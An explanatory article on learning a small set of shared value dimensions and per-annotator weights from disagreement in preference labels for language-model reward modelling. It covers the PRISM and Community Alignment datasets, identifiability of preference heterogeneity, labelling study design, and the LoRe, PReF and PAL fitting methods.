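# Learning a Small Set of Value Dimensions from Annotator Disagreement

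## What it means to factor disagreement into value dimensions

Companies train language models partly on the judgements of annotators, people who read a prompt and two candidate responses and mark the better one. Annotators often disagree, especially about religion, politics or family life. Factoring that disagreement means explaining it by a small number of qualities, called dimensions, that everyone responds to, but to different degrees, called weights. For example, two people may both want answers to be frank and gentle, but disagree about a response that is franker and less gentle than the alternative. A fitting procedure estimates the dimensions and weights from the annotators' choices alone, so nobody has to name the dimensions beforehand.

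Researchers hope that the dimensions represent values, so that people from different countries or communities differ mainly in how they weigh the same few concerns. The dimensions may instead reflect other preferences, such as a taste for bulleted lists, or may result from who happened to take part and what they read. Most of the difficulty is in telling these cases apart.

### A table that is mostly empty

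Annotators' choices can be arranged in a table with one row for each annotator and one column for each item, where an item is a prompt with two candidate responses. A cell holds 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. It is blank if they never saw the item, and nearly every cell is blank.

Two public datasets show how blank the table of annotators and items can be. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, on any subject, on their values, or on an issue disputed in their community. Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Any two of these ratings can be converted into a choice of the higher-rated response. The dataset has 27,172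 sets of rated responses, but because participants wrote their own prompts, no two judged the same item. If each person is a row and each item a column, every column has one filled cell and 1,499 blanks. Disagreement therefore has to be inferred by comparing how different people judged similar items.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a denser dataset, Community Alignment. It holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, with a median of 67 per annotator. In each comparison, the annotator chose one of four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, but ten people fill only about 0.3% of a prompt's column.

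Factoring disagreement by annotator requires knowing who made each comparison. HH, an older dataset that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but no record of who made which, so nobody can factor it this way, however large it is.

### From choices to rewards

To get from ones and zeros to weights, one needs a rule that links a choice to something measurable about the two responses. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a number, its reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

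P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If the first response's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. This lead is called the log-odds because it is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the first response, so a lead of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

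Standard practice fits one reward for everybody. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this presumes a single preference mechanism common to all annotators. The factored version drops that presumption and keeps the rest. Each response gets a short list of features, say f₁ and f₂, which are the same for every annotator. Each annotator gets a weight vector, a list of equally many numbers, and that person's reward for a response is the weighted sum:

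reward = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) defines an individual's reward this way and uses it in the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of a choice are then the annotator's weights times the difference in features between the two responses. The full table of log-odds, including its blank cells, becomes the product of two smaller tables, one of weights and one of feature differences. The number of dimensions is the rank, K. With 1,000 annotators, 1,000 items and two dimensions, 4,000 numbers replace a million.

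Language models can produce too many different texts for each to have its own separately learned set of features, as Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) explain in *LoRe*. They instead compute a response's features from its embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents the text. Responses with similar embeddings get similar features, so a choice on one item carries information about another. Without this, the PRISM table could not be usefully factored, because it has only one filled cell per column.

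### Two annotators and two items

Suppose the first feature measures how frank a response is and the second measures how gentle it is. Annotator A has weights (3, 1) and annotator B has weights (1, 3). Both like frankness and gentleness, but A cares more about frankness and B cares more about gentleness.

On one item, the first response is one unit franker and one unit less gentle than the second, so the feature difference is (1, −1). A's log-odds are 3 − 1 = 2 and B's are 1 − 3 = −2. On another item, the first response is one unit franker and one unit gentler, so the difference is (1, 1) and both annotators have log-odds of 4.

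| Difference in features | A, weights (3, 1) | B, weights (1, 3) | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +2: first response, 88% | −2: first response, 12% | 50% |
| (1, 1) | +4: first response, 98% | +4: first response, 98% | 98% |

Annotators disagree only on items that force a trade-off between value dimensions. Someone who labelled only (1, 1) items would give the same labels with A's weights as with B's.

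Carelessness alone cannot explain B's pattern. A common refinement of Bradley–Terry gives each annotator one extra number, which multiplies the shared reward and is larger for people whose choices follow it more closely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that a single number, fixed across all contexts, captures too little of how people differ, and the example supports this. Lowering the number moves an annotator towards 50% but never past it to the other side, where B is on the trade-off item. B's pattern therefore needs a second dimension, or at least a weight that can change sign. Carelessness can still affect the size of the weights, though. An annotator with weights (6, 2) has the same priorities as A but chooses the first response 98% of the time, compared with 88% for A. The choices alone cannot show whether that person cares more than A or answers more consistently.

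Alignment researchers took an interest because of the last column of the table. If A and B contribute equally many labels and the fit ignores who gave them, it predicts 50% for the trade-off item, with no difference in reward. Two indifferent annotators, each with weights of (2, 2), would produce the same 50%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the effect in general terms, explaining that disagreement only shrinks the margin between the two rewards when a model learns from the proportion of annotators who favour a response. Taking a majority vote first is worse in one respect, because it discards the minority's labels entirely.

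*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the practical consequences of this loss with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. This harms the students who need the grant far more than it benefits the majority. The paper also proves that, given unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, a pooled fit in such cases ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. Borda count measures how often people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. A factored reward at least keeps A and B separate, although someone still has to decide what the chatbot should do about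 them.

Training a separate reward model for each person would also keep people's preferences separate, but it would need far more data than anyone supplies. Shenfeld and colleagues say it usually takes thousands of labels per person. Bose and colleagues use embeddings with 4,096 numbers, so even the simplest individual model has 4,096 coefficients to estimate, while the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. With shared features, a new annotator needs only K weights, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) claims that very few comparisons are enough to find them. Shenfeld and colleagues say 10 to 20 well-chosen questions are enough.

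### Older versions of the idea

Psychologists were factoring people's answers long before language models existed. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, spoke to the American Psychological Association about how to classify temperaments and how to isolate distinct mental abilities. His methods allowed for several underlying factors, where Charles Spearman's had allowed for one. If people who agree with one statement in a questionnaire also tend to agree with certain others, a common factor may underlie all of those statements. This kind of work, applied to values, produced the two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues rely on both.

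Spatial models of voting in political science place legislators and proposals at points in a shared space, and a legislator tends to vote for whichever alternative is nearer. Some reward models similarly give each annotator an "ideal point" in the same space as the responses, and the annotator tends to prefer the response nearer to it.

The method comes most directly from recommender systems, which use a matrix whose rows are customers, columns are films and filled cells are ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes some dimensions that are recognisable, such as quirkiness, and others that are "completely uninterpretable". Uninterpretable dimensions hardly matter to a film service, because a recommendation can be good even if nobody can name the dimension behind it. But someone using the same arithmetic to learn about values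 needs to know what the dimensions represent.

### Compression, prediction and outlook

When a researcher reports that annotators' disagreement "comes down to three dimensions", the claim could be about compression, prediction or outlook. The compression claim is that three dimensions are enough to reproduce the labels already collected. The prediction claim is that weights estimated from some of a person's choices predict that person's other choices. The outlook claim is that the dimensions are moral positions that people hold, and would hold even if they had never labelled anything. The compression claim doesn't imply either of the other two.

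A model with few dimensions can fit the labels without learning anything beyond them. This can happen if each item has only one label, as in PRISM, and its features can take any value. If every annotator has a weight of 1, and each item's feature difference is +10 where the annotator chose the first response and −10 where the annotator chose the second, one dimension reproduces every label almost perfectly. Computing features from embeddings makes this harder but still possible. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted two low-rank models to the same part of Community Alignment. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, got 99.5% of its training choices right but only 61% of the held-out test choices. The paper's own model, which was more heavily constrained, got 72.5% right in training but did better on the test,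 at 67%.

The prediction claim needs a stricter test than accuracy on new items, because a model can score well without capturing how people differ. In the two-annotator example, if nine test items in ten are of the (1, 1) kind and one is a trade-off, a model that gives both annotators the average weights, (2, 2), is right about 93% of the time. A model that uses their true weights is right 97% of the time. Nearly all of the accuracy comes from what A and B have in common, even though their priorities are mirror images. The relevant measure is therefore the gain from using each person's own weights. Eldagla and colleagues measured it by fitting the full model and then replacing each person's weights with the shared ones. On Community Alignment, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise, and on PRISM they found no reliable gain either. This is serious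 evidence against the prediction claim for these two datasets. It is weaker evidence about people, because the study used embeddings from a single reward model, and Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed fainter preferences or preferences that those embeddings encode differently.

Accurate prediction would not show that the dimensions capture annotators' outlooks either. The code released with LoRe stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a programming list, so the rejected responses reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. Eldagla and colleagues found that all the model's dimensions had converged on this punctuation, and that it predicted about 98% of held-out choices. Once they formatted both sides alike, accuracy fell to about 59%. This was a bug and an extreme case, but length, layout or fluency could mislead less obviously,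 since people do respond to them.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express firm preferences that the task captures well, some express half-formed preferences that the task itself helps to shape, and some express no preference at all. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. They trace other disagreements to ambiguous texts, unclear instructions and the design of the rating scale. Their survey also includes some of the better evidence that labels reflect people's outlooks. In one study of offensive language, people's moral values influenced their judgements more than their region or cultural background did. Outlooks therefore probably do affect labels, but it is harder to say whether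 a particular fitted dimension reflects one. Kirk and colleagues asked the PRISM participants beforehand which qualities they wanted in a model, and these stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for their choices.

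## Collecting labels that can reveal a difference in values

Whoever designs a labelling study chooses which answers annotators can give and which responses they compare. Both choices limit what the labels can reveal, whatever model someone later fits to them.

### What an even split can mean

Suppose 1,000 anonymous people each compare the same two responses once, and each response gets 500 votes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that three different populations could produce this split: one divided into two camps, one in which everyone is undecided and answers at random, and one in which everyone would rather abstain but clicks something only because the form requires it. Recruiting another million people would not help tell them apart, because all three populations would still split evenly.

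Their model defines a person's lean on the item as the chance that they prefer the first response minus the chance that they prefer the second. The two chances need not add up to 100%, since the person may have no preference. Three quantities describe the population. The aggregate preference, μ, is the average lean. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the lean across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same lean, and 1 if half the population always prefers the first response and the other half always prefers the second. The non-binary mass, α, is the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it, because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the two.

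If people without a preference in effect toss a fair coin, the share choosing the first response is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous forced choices therefore fix μ. They leave the other two quantities free within wide limits:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Even a clear majority doesn't show how much people differ. If 70% choose the first response, μ is 0.4, but τ could be zero, if every person would choose it 70% of the time, or 0.84, if 70% of people always choose it and 30% never do. The same result could also occur if 40% firmly prefer it and the remaining 60% have no preference and split evenly. Assuming an even split also makes forced choice look better than it may be, because even μ would be wrong if people without a preference mostly clicked whichever response appeared first.

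### Asking twice, and allowing "neither"

Asking the same person the same question again separates people with firm opposing views from people who are undecided or would rather abstain. Allowing "neither" as an answer separates those last two groups from each other.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person contradicts their earlier answer | Answers of "neither", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
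| Everyone undecided | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone would rather abstain | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real populations are mixtures, and for these Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple identity. Someone with lean m chooses the first response with probability (1 + m)/2, so two independent answers from that person differ with probability (1 − m²)/2. The average of m² across people is μ² + τ, by the definition of variance, so people contradict themselves at an average rate of (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Two different people disagree at a rate of (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

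disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ/2

If different people disagree 45% of the time and individuals contradict themselves 20% of the time, the gap is 25 percentage points and τ is 0.5. The 45% also implies that μ² is 0.1, so the variance of the labels is 0.9. Stable differences between people account for 0.5 of that 0.9, or a little over half. The remaining 0.4 comes from inconsistency or forced answers. Repeated labels cannot separate the two, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

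The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their lean is accounted for. That assumption fails if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose nobody has a stable preference, so both rates would be 50% without memory, but half the annotators repeat their earlier answer because they remember it. The measured rate of self-contradiction then falls to 25%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.5 when the true value is zero.

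Even a correct estimate of τ doesn't show that people hold different values, because, as Saravanan and colleagues point out, an annotator who consistently reads the instructions in an unusual way also raises τ. A τ near zero is more informative, because it means the item has no stable difference for a factor model to explain.

Their experiments are entirely simulated. They built populations whose forced-choice results matched, then tested whether a decision rule could identify when disagreement called for averaging out noise, personalising, or asking people more. With forced choices alone, the rule performed close to chance. With only repeats or only abstention added, it still confused two of the three cases. It reliably identified all three only when both were added. Because the simulated data came from the same model as the proofs, the results confirm the algebra but are not evidence about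 how real annotators behave.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps even when nobody labels an item twice. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a broad class of estimation methods cannot recover from anonymous labels how much people's reward differences vary. Pairs of labels from the same person on different items are enough. A model is trained on these pairs to predict how often one person gives two particular answers together, and it can then estimate this for the same item labelled twice. The estimate depends on how well the model generalises from one item to another.

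### Hidden groups and a third option

Persistent disagreement gives one number per item, but a factor model requires knowing which weight vectors people have and how common each is. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask whether choices between two responses can reveal this. They assume the same weighted-sum reward as a factored model, with known features and infinitely many people who each make one comparison.

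Their counterexample is a population in which half the people have some weight vector and the other half have its exact opposite. The two halves' choices average to 50% on every possible item, so the data are identical whether people hold strong opposing views, mild opposing views or no views.

Adding a third response changes this. Suppose the weight on frankness is 2 for half the population and −2 for the other half, and three responses have frankness 1, 0 and −1. Each person picks a favourite with probabilities proportional to e raised to the reward, which is the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to several options. The frankest and least frank responses each get 44% of the choices, and the middle one gets 12%. In an indifferent population, each would get a third. With weights of 1 and −1, the middle response would get 24%. The middle response's low share therefore shows that the population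 is split and roughly how far apart the two groups' weights are.

Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general theorem that one choice per person from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights, provided extreme weights are rare enough, features vary in every direction, and what people see is unrelated to what they want. Letting people write their own prompts may violate the last condition, since a devout person is probably more likely to ask about religion.

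In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for a different model, in which utilities follow a normal distribution. Two options' utilities are correlated when people who like one also tend to like the other. Best-of-three choices determine a single pattern of correlations, whereas pairwise comparisons are compatible with infinitely many. The result matters here because a factor model summarises these correlations, but the practical gains were small. On data about sushi, jokes and films, training the model on best-of-three choices instead of pairwise comparisons improved its predictions by up to about five percentage points, but it still barely outperformed a simpler model that ignored correlations.

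Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the third option on simulated people with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated person chose once from either two or three personality statements, and an algorithm tried to recover the groups and train a model for each. With three statements instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite groups and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell slightly for the remaining group, from 65.1% to 63.4%. The third option therefore helped where the theory predicted, but accuracy stayed well below the 71% to 77% scored by models that knew the true groups and had far more data.

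The abstract extends the impossibility result to any finite number of comparisons per person, but the proof covers only one. With two comparisons from the same person, the counterexample fails. If the responses in each comparison differ by one unit of frankness, people with weights of 2 or −2 give matching answers 79% of the time, whereas indifferent people do so 50% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues note that with enough varied comparisons, one can work out each person's weights. A dataset that records who made each choice is therefore much more useful for detecting differences in values than an anonymous one, even if every choice is between two responses.

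### Candidates that are too alike

Persistent disagreement depends on the item as well as the annotators. If two responses to a question about grief are both secular, religious and secular annotators have little to disagree about, and τ may be close to zero even though their values differ. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues investigated how often candidate responses are too similar to reveal such differences.

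The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel recommendations. For each prompt, they prepared two responses from opposite ends of a known value dimension and a balanced response between them. Most prompts concerned one of the two World Values Survey dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational or survival versus self-expression. Each participant saw 20 prompts in a local language and chose among the three prepared responses and a default answer from a Llama model. Separately, 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and another model, GPT-4o, judged where each answer fell on the two dimensions. Its judgments matched the known labels of the prepared responses 80% to 91% of the time.

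People's scores in every country were spread widely around the balanced position. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values.

Some of the human spread, and so part of the 41%, is probably noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts across the two dimensions, so perhaps seven on each. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, would average 0.5 over many prompts, but over seven prompts their average would typically differ from that by about 0.15. A population of random choosers would therefore look moderately diverse. This noise does not affect the evidence about the models' answers. When a model produced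 four candidates by the usual independent random sampling, the set contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, since different wording can express the same values.

To make the candidate responses differ, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four together and told it that they should "represent diverse values", without naming any particular values in the instruction. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival responses.

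To test how the choice of candidates affects learning, the researchers had GPT-4o choose between responses to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, such as tradition, and then trained models on those choices. With PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended value more than the untuned model did in only about half of comparisons, which is close to chance. With the dissimilar candidates, the figure was around 70% to 90%. Even an annotator who always chose by a single value could hardly have taught the models anything from the original responses, so recruiting more diverse people would not have fixed the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much real annotators care about these values, because GPT-4o supplied all the labels.

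Dissimilar candidate responses also make the results harder to interpret. If researchers ask for responses that differ in values, a fitted model is more likely to find value dimensions, and those dimensions will account for more of the disagreement than they would in ordinary conversations. A model asked for a traditional answer may also make it longer or more formal every time, and then researchers can't use the choices to distinguish a preference for tradition from a preference for formality. They can check for this by writing several versions of each position in different styles.

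### How PRISM and Community Alignment differ

PRISM was designed to record many kinds of people talking about what matters to them, and Community Alignment to make people's choices comparable.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Participants wrote them | Researchers set some, annotators wrote others |
| First set of responses | Up to four, from different models | Three dissimilar responses and one default |
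| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Written reasons | At the end of a conversation | For 44% of comparisons |

According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the original study recruited 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and matched them to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Another 33 country-specific studies recruited the remaining 900 or so, about 27 people per study. Participants had to speak English, and the sample leans towards white and Western people. The models were instructed to answer in under 50 words so that length would matter less, and the rating slider hid its numerical score so that participants would not fix on a number. After the first message, participants continued with the model they had rated highest and rated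 two of its responses at each turn. Two responses from one model are likely to be more alike than responses from several, so these later ratings probably reveal less about values.

Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave the PRISM participants no guidelines on what makes a good response. This let participants apply personal standards that guidelines would suppress. It also let them interpret the task differently from one another, and these differences can be as stable as values.

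PRISM's ratings rank up to four responses for each opening prompt, and each Community Alignment label is a choice from four, so both contain the three-way information that the identification theorems require. A researcher who splits them into separate pairs and drops the annotator's identity loses that information. The datasets differ more in their items. Only Community Alignment has items labeled by more than one person, so it is the only one that lets researchers directly measure how often people disagree about the same item.

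### What each design choice costs

Measuring self-contradiction precisely takes many repeats for a single item, but only a few per annotator across a whole dataset. If 100 people answer one question twice and 20 contradict themselves, the margin of error on that 20% is about 8 percentage points, so τ is uncertain by at least 0.16 either way. But the identity also holds for averages over items. If 1,000 annotators each give 60 labels and six of those are repeats, a tenth of the labels yields 6,000 repeated pairs, and the margin on the average rate of self-contradiction is only about one point. Spacing the repeats far apart and swapping the order of the responses makes it harder to answer from memory. A gap of weeks would help more, but it would also cost more and give people time to change their minds. Kirk and colleagues brought 530 PRISM participants back after two years for a different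 experiment, paying £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes, or roughly £5,500 in all.

Letting annotators answer "neither" reduces the number of usable choices, but the loss is smaller than it looks because many of the missing choices would have been random guesses. A more serious worry is that tired annotators may use the option to avoid reading, or that people in one country may use it more readily than people in another. Saravanan and colleagues caution that a single abstention rate does not distinguish "equally good" from "cannot compare", so separate buttons for the two would make abstentions easier to interpret. They suggest collecting repeats on a smaller calibration subset. Abstentions could be collected the same way, so that most annotators could keep making simple choices.

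Using shared items leaves fewer labels for new ones. A budget of 60,000 labels covers 60,000 items if each has one label, but only 6,000 if ten people judge each. Researchers must also choose the prompts for shared items, and these may not be what people would ask a chatbot. However, shared items let researchers measure disagreement between people directly and compare populations on the same items. Even with ten labels, the most obvious estimate of τ for an evenly split item is too low by 0.1 on average, although Saravanan and colleagues provide a correction. Community Alignment's mixture of set and self-written prompts is a sensible compromise, because the set prompts can support the comparisons while the others keep the data close to real use.

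The number of labels each person needs depends on how many weights the model has to estimate for them and how varied the items are. With three dimensions, each person would have to make at least three comparisons even if we knew the exact probability behind each choice. A single choice gives only a very rough estimate of that probability, so each person needs to make more than three. Repeating the same kind of item doesn't help, because it keeps measuring the same combination of weights. With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per person means including fewer people, which suits a study of individuals better than a study of how common each outlook is.

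Comparing populations requires enough people in each one, however large the total sample. With 27 people, an estimate that half a country prefers one response has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With the 3,000 people per country in Zhang and colleagues' survey, the margin is under two points. The annotators for the Community Alignment dataset are a separate, smaller group, hired through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. The subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity has 2,215 people across the five countries, an average of about 440 per country, for a margin of roughly five points. These margins assume random sampling, and matching a sample to the census on age and gender does not make it representative in its values. People who sign up for online work, and in PRISM's case do it in English, may differ from their neighbours in the values the study measures.

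## Fitting a low-rank model of annotators' preferences

Fitting a low-rank model starts with choosing a formula for how annotators differ. The formula can treat each annotator as a blend of a few shared tastes, a set of likes and dislikes, a preferred point on a scale, or a member of a type. This choice limits which differences the fit can find.

Most of these models are fitted by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting their parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. This loss is about 0.13 for a choice given a probability of 88% and about 2.1 for one given 12%, so confident mistakes add the most to the total loss.

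### LoRe: blends of shared tastes

LoRe starts from the embedding that an existing reward model produces for a prompt and response. Bose and colleagues leave that reward model unchanged and learn a table of coefficients, with K rows and 4,096 columns, that converts the embedding into K features:

features = coefficient table × embedding

An annotator's reward is a weighted sum of these features. All annotators share the coefficient table, which is the basis, but each has their own weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. The fit adjusts the basis and all the weights together. It averages the loss over each annotator's labels before combining annotators, so someone with 100 labels has no more influence on the basis than someone with 10. Bose and colleagues also describe versions that replace the table with a small neural network, which can compute more complicated features.

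LoRe assumes that everyone blends the same K tastes and that each person's weights add up to the same total. In the earlier example, annotator A's weights on frankness and gentleness were (3, 1) and B's were (1, 3). Both pairs add up to 4, so LoRe can represent both people if we divide the weights by 4 and multiply the features by 4. An annotator with weights (6, 2) has A's priorities at twice the strength. No blend of A's and B's tastes reproduces that, so LoRe would need a third dimension to represent strength.

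The basis also has many coefficients relative to the amount of data. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, 643 annotators made an average of 3.84 training comparisons each, or about 2,500 in total. Even one dimension has 4,096 coefficients, so many different bases could fit those comparisons equally well.

### PReF: likes and dislikes of any strength

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, uses the same weighted sum, but its weights can be negative and of any size. A small language model learns to produce the features.

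Fitting weights and features together is unstable because the model multiplies one unknown by the other. Suppose there is one dimension and the correct log-odds for a choice are 4. A weight of 2 and a feature difference of 2 give the right answer, and so do −2 and −2. Halfway between these solutions, both numbers are 0 and the model predicts 50%, which is worse than either. This becomes a practical problem when there are many annotators and the weights start at random values. If ten people agree about an item but five start with positive weights and five with negative ones, the first five labels push the item's feature up and the other five push it down. These effects cancel, and the final fit depends on the random starting values. If the features were already known, finding the weights would be an ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't have this problem.

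Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the label table. An SVD rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one reproduces. Each pattern has one number per annotator and one per item, and multiplying the two gives its contribution to a cell. For A and B, the table of log-odds was:

| | Item (1, −1) | Item (1, 1) |
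|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | −2 | 4 |

The larger pattern assigns 1 to both annotators and 0 and 4 to the items. The other assigns 1 to A, −1 to B, and 2 and 0 to the items. Adding the two patterns reproduces the table. The annotators' numbers become starting weights and the items' numbers become starting features, so people who answer alike start with similar weights and their labels move the model in the same direction. The SVD describes A and B by what they share and how they differ, rather than by frankness and gentleness, although both descriptions reproduce the table exactly.

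The true log-odds are unknown, so PReF runs the SVD on the 0/1 labels instead. This is a crude substitute, because an evenly split item should have log-odds of 0 but its labels average 0.5. PReF keeps the K largest patterns, trains the language model to predict each item's values on them, and then refines the features and the annotators' weights together by maximum likelihood.

The refinement includes a penalty on the squared weights. Halving every weight and doubling every feature leaves all predictions unchanged, so without a penalty the weights and features can drift to extreme values. Penalizing only the weights doesn't prevent this, since they could keep shrinking while the features grew, but training presumably stops before that goes far, as it lasts only 500 or 1,000 steps. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models from different random seeds with and without each safeguard. Performance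 varied much more between runs without the SVD start, especially for new annotators, and removing the penalty also increased the variation.

The SVD initialization needs several annotators per item, which PRISM lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate the PRISM participants, with 50 simulated participants judging each pair of responses. This produced about 110,000 labels, or 3% of the full table. A basis fitted to these labels describes the preferences GPT-4o simulated, which may differ from the participants' actual preferences.

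For a new annotator, PReF chooses each question by picking the comparison whose log-odds are most uncertain given the answers so far. After several (1, 1) items, for example, the next question should be a (1, −1) item. PReF can also generate a pair of responses with the features it needs. Questions with predictable answers provide little information, because the information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first response. A 50% question therefore provides about 13 times as much information as a 98% one. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

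### What the sign constraint does

Suppose annotators disagree only about informality, which some like and others dislike equally strongly. PReF can represent them with one dimension and weights of 1 and −1, but LoRe can't do this with one dimension because each annotator's weights must add up to 1. Everyone would have a weight of 1, which is the same as the pooled model. Dropping that rule wouldn't help, because weights still couldn't be negative. Annotators could care about informality to different degrees, with weights such as 0.5 and 3, but they couldn't have opposite preferences.

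LoRe therefore needs two dimensions here, one for informality and one for its opposite:

reward = w₁ × informality − w₂ × informality = (w₁ − w₂) × informality

Weights of (1, 0) now mean that an annotator likes informality, (0, 1) that they dislike it, and (0.5, 0.5) that they are indifferent. A weight of zero on informality therefore indicates dislike, but is easy to misread as indifference.

The two methods don't always differ by one dimension. A and B need two in either method, because they have something in common as well as something to disagree about. Since LoRe's weights add up to 1, its two-dimensional reward can be rewritten as:

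reward = feature₂ + w₁ × (feature₁ − feature₂)

The first term is the same for everyone, and the second contains all the disagreement. In general, LoRe with K dimensions has one shared term and K − 1 ways for people to differ. PReF has no built-in shared term, so it needs a dimension for whatever everyone wants to the same degree. The counts differ only when there is no such common preference, as in the informality example, so one paper may report two dimensions and another only one for the same people.

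### PAL: a preferred amount

Many people prefer a moderate amount of a quality, but a weighted sum can only represent a preference for more or less of it. Suppose an annotator who prefers a strictness of 2 judges three answers to a parent whose teenager keeps missing curfew. The answers have strictness 0, 2 and 3, so the annotator ranks 2 first, 3 second and 0 last. A positive weight on strictness would rank 3 first and a negative weight would rank 0 first, but no weight would rank 2 above both of the others.

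Ideal-point models, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, use distance instead. *PAL*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), applies them to reward modelling. With the logistic link, the rule is:

log-odds = (second response's distance from ideal)² − (first response's distance from ideal)²

The annotator above picks 2 over 3 with log-odds of 1 − 0 = 1, or 73% of the time, and 3 over 0 with log-odds of 4 − 1 = 3, or 95% of the time.

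Multiplying out the squares shows how this relates to a weighted sum. If a is the ideal level and x₁ and x₂ are the strictness of the two responses:

log-odds = 2a × (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁² − x₂²)

The first term is a feature difference with a personal weight of 2a. The second is the difference in another feature, strictness squared, which has the same weight for everyone. LoRe or PReF could therefore reproduce an ideal-point model if their features included the square. A neural network can compute the square, but LoRe's coefficient table cannot unless the embedding already contains it.

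PAL's formula lets people differ in the level of strictness they prefer but not in how much strictness matters to them, so the model can't represent an annotator who doesn't care about strictness. Distinguishing a preferred level from "more is better" also requires responses on both sides of people's preferred levels. If every response is milder than every annotator would like, everyone picks the stricter of the two each time.

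In PAL's main version, a neural network maps responses into a multidimensional space, and each annotator's ideal point is a blend of K prototype points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The fit starts from random prototypes and weights. For each batch of comparisons, it measures the distances between responses and ideal points, then adjusts everything to reduce the loss. If the prototypes are at strictness 1 and 3, the model can place a newcomer whose ideal is 5 no higher than 3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and LoRe has it too, since it can only represent a newcomer as a blend of the tastes already in its basis.

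Another version lets the ideal depend on the prompt, since the same person may want strict advice about drink-driving and relaxed advice about homework. It scores responses by angle instead of distance, and Bose and colleagues show that it is a special case of their weighted sum. The two families are therefore similar when neural networks supply the features.

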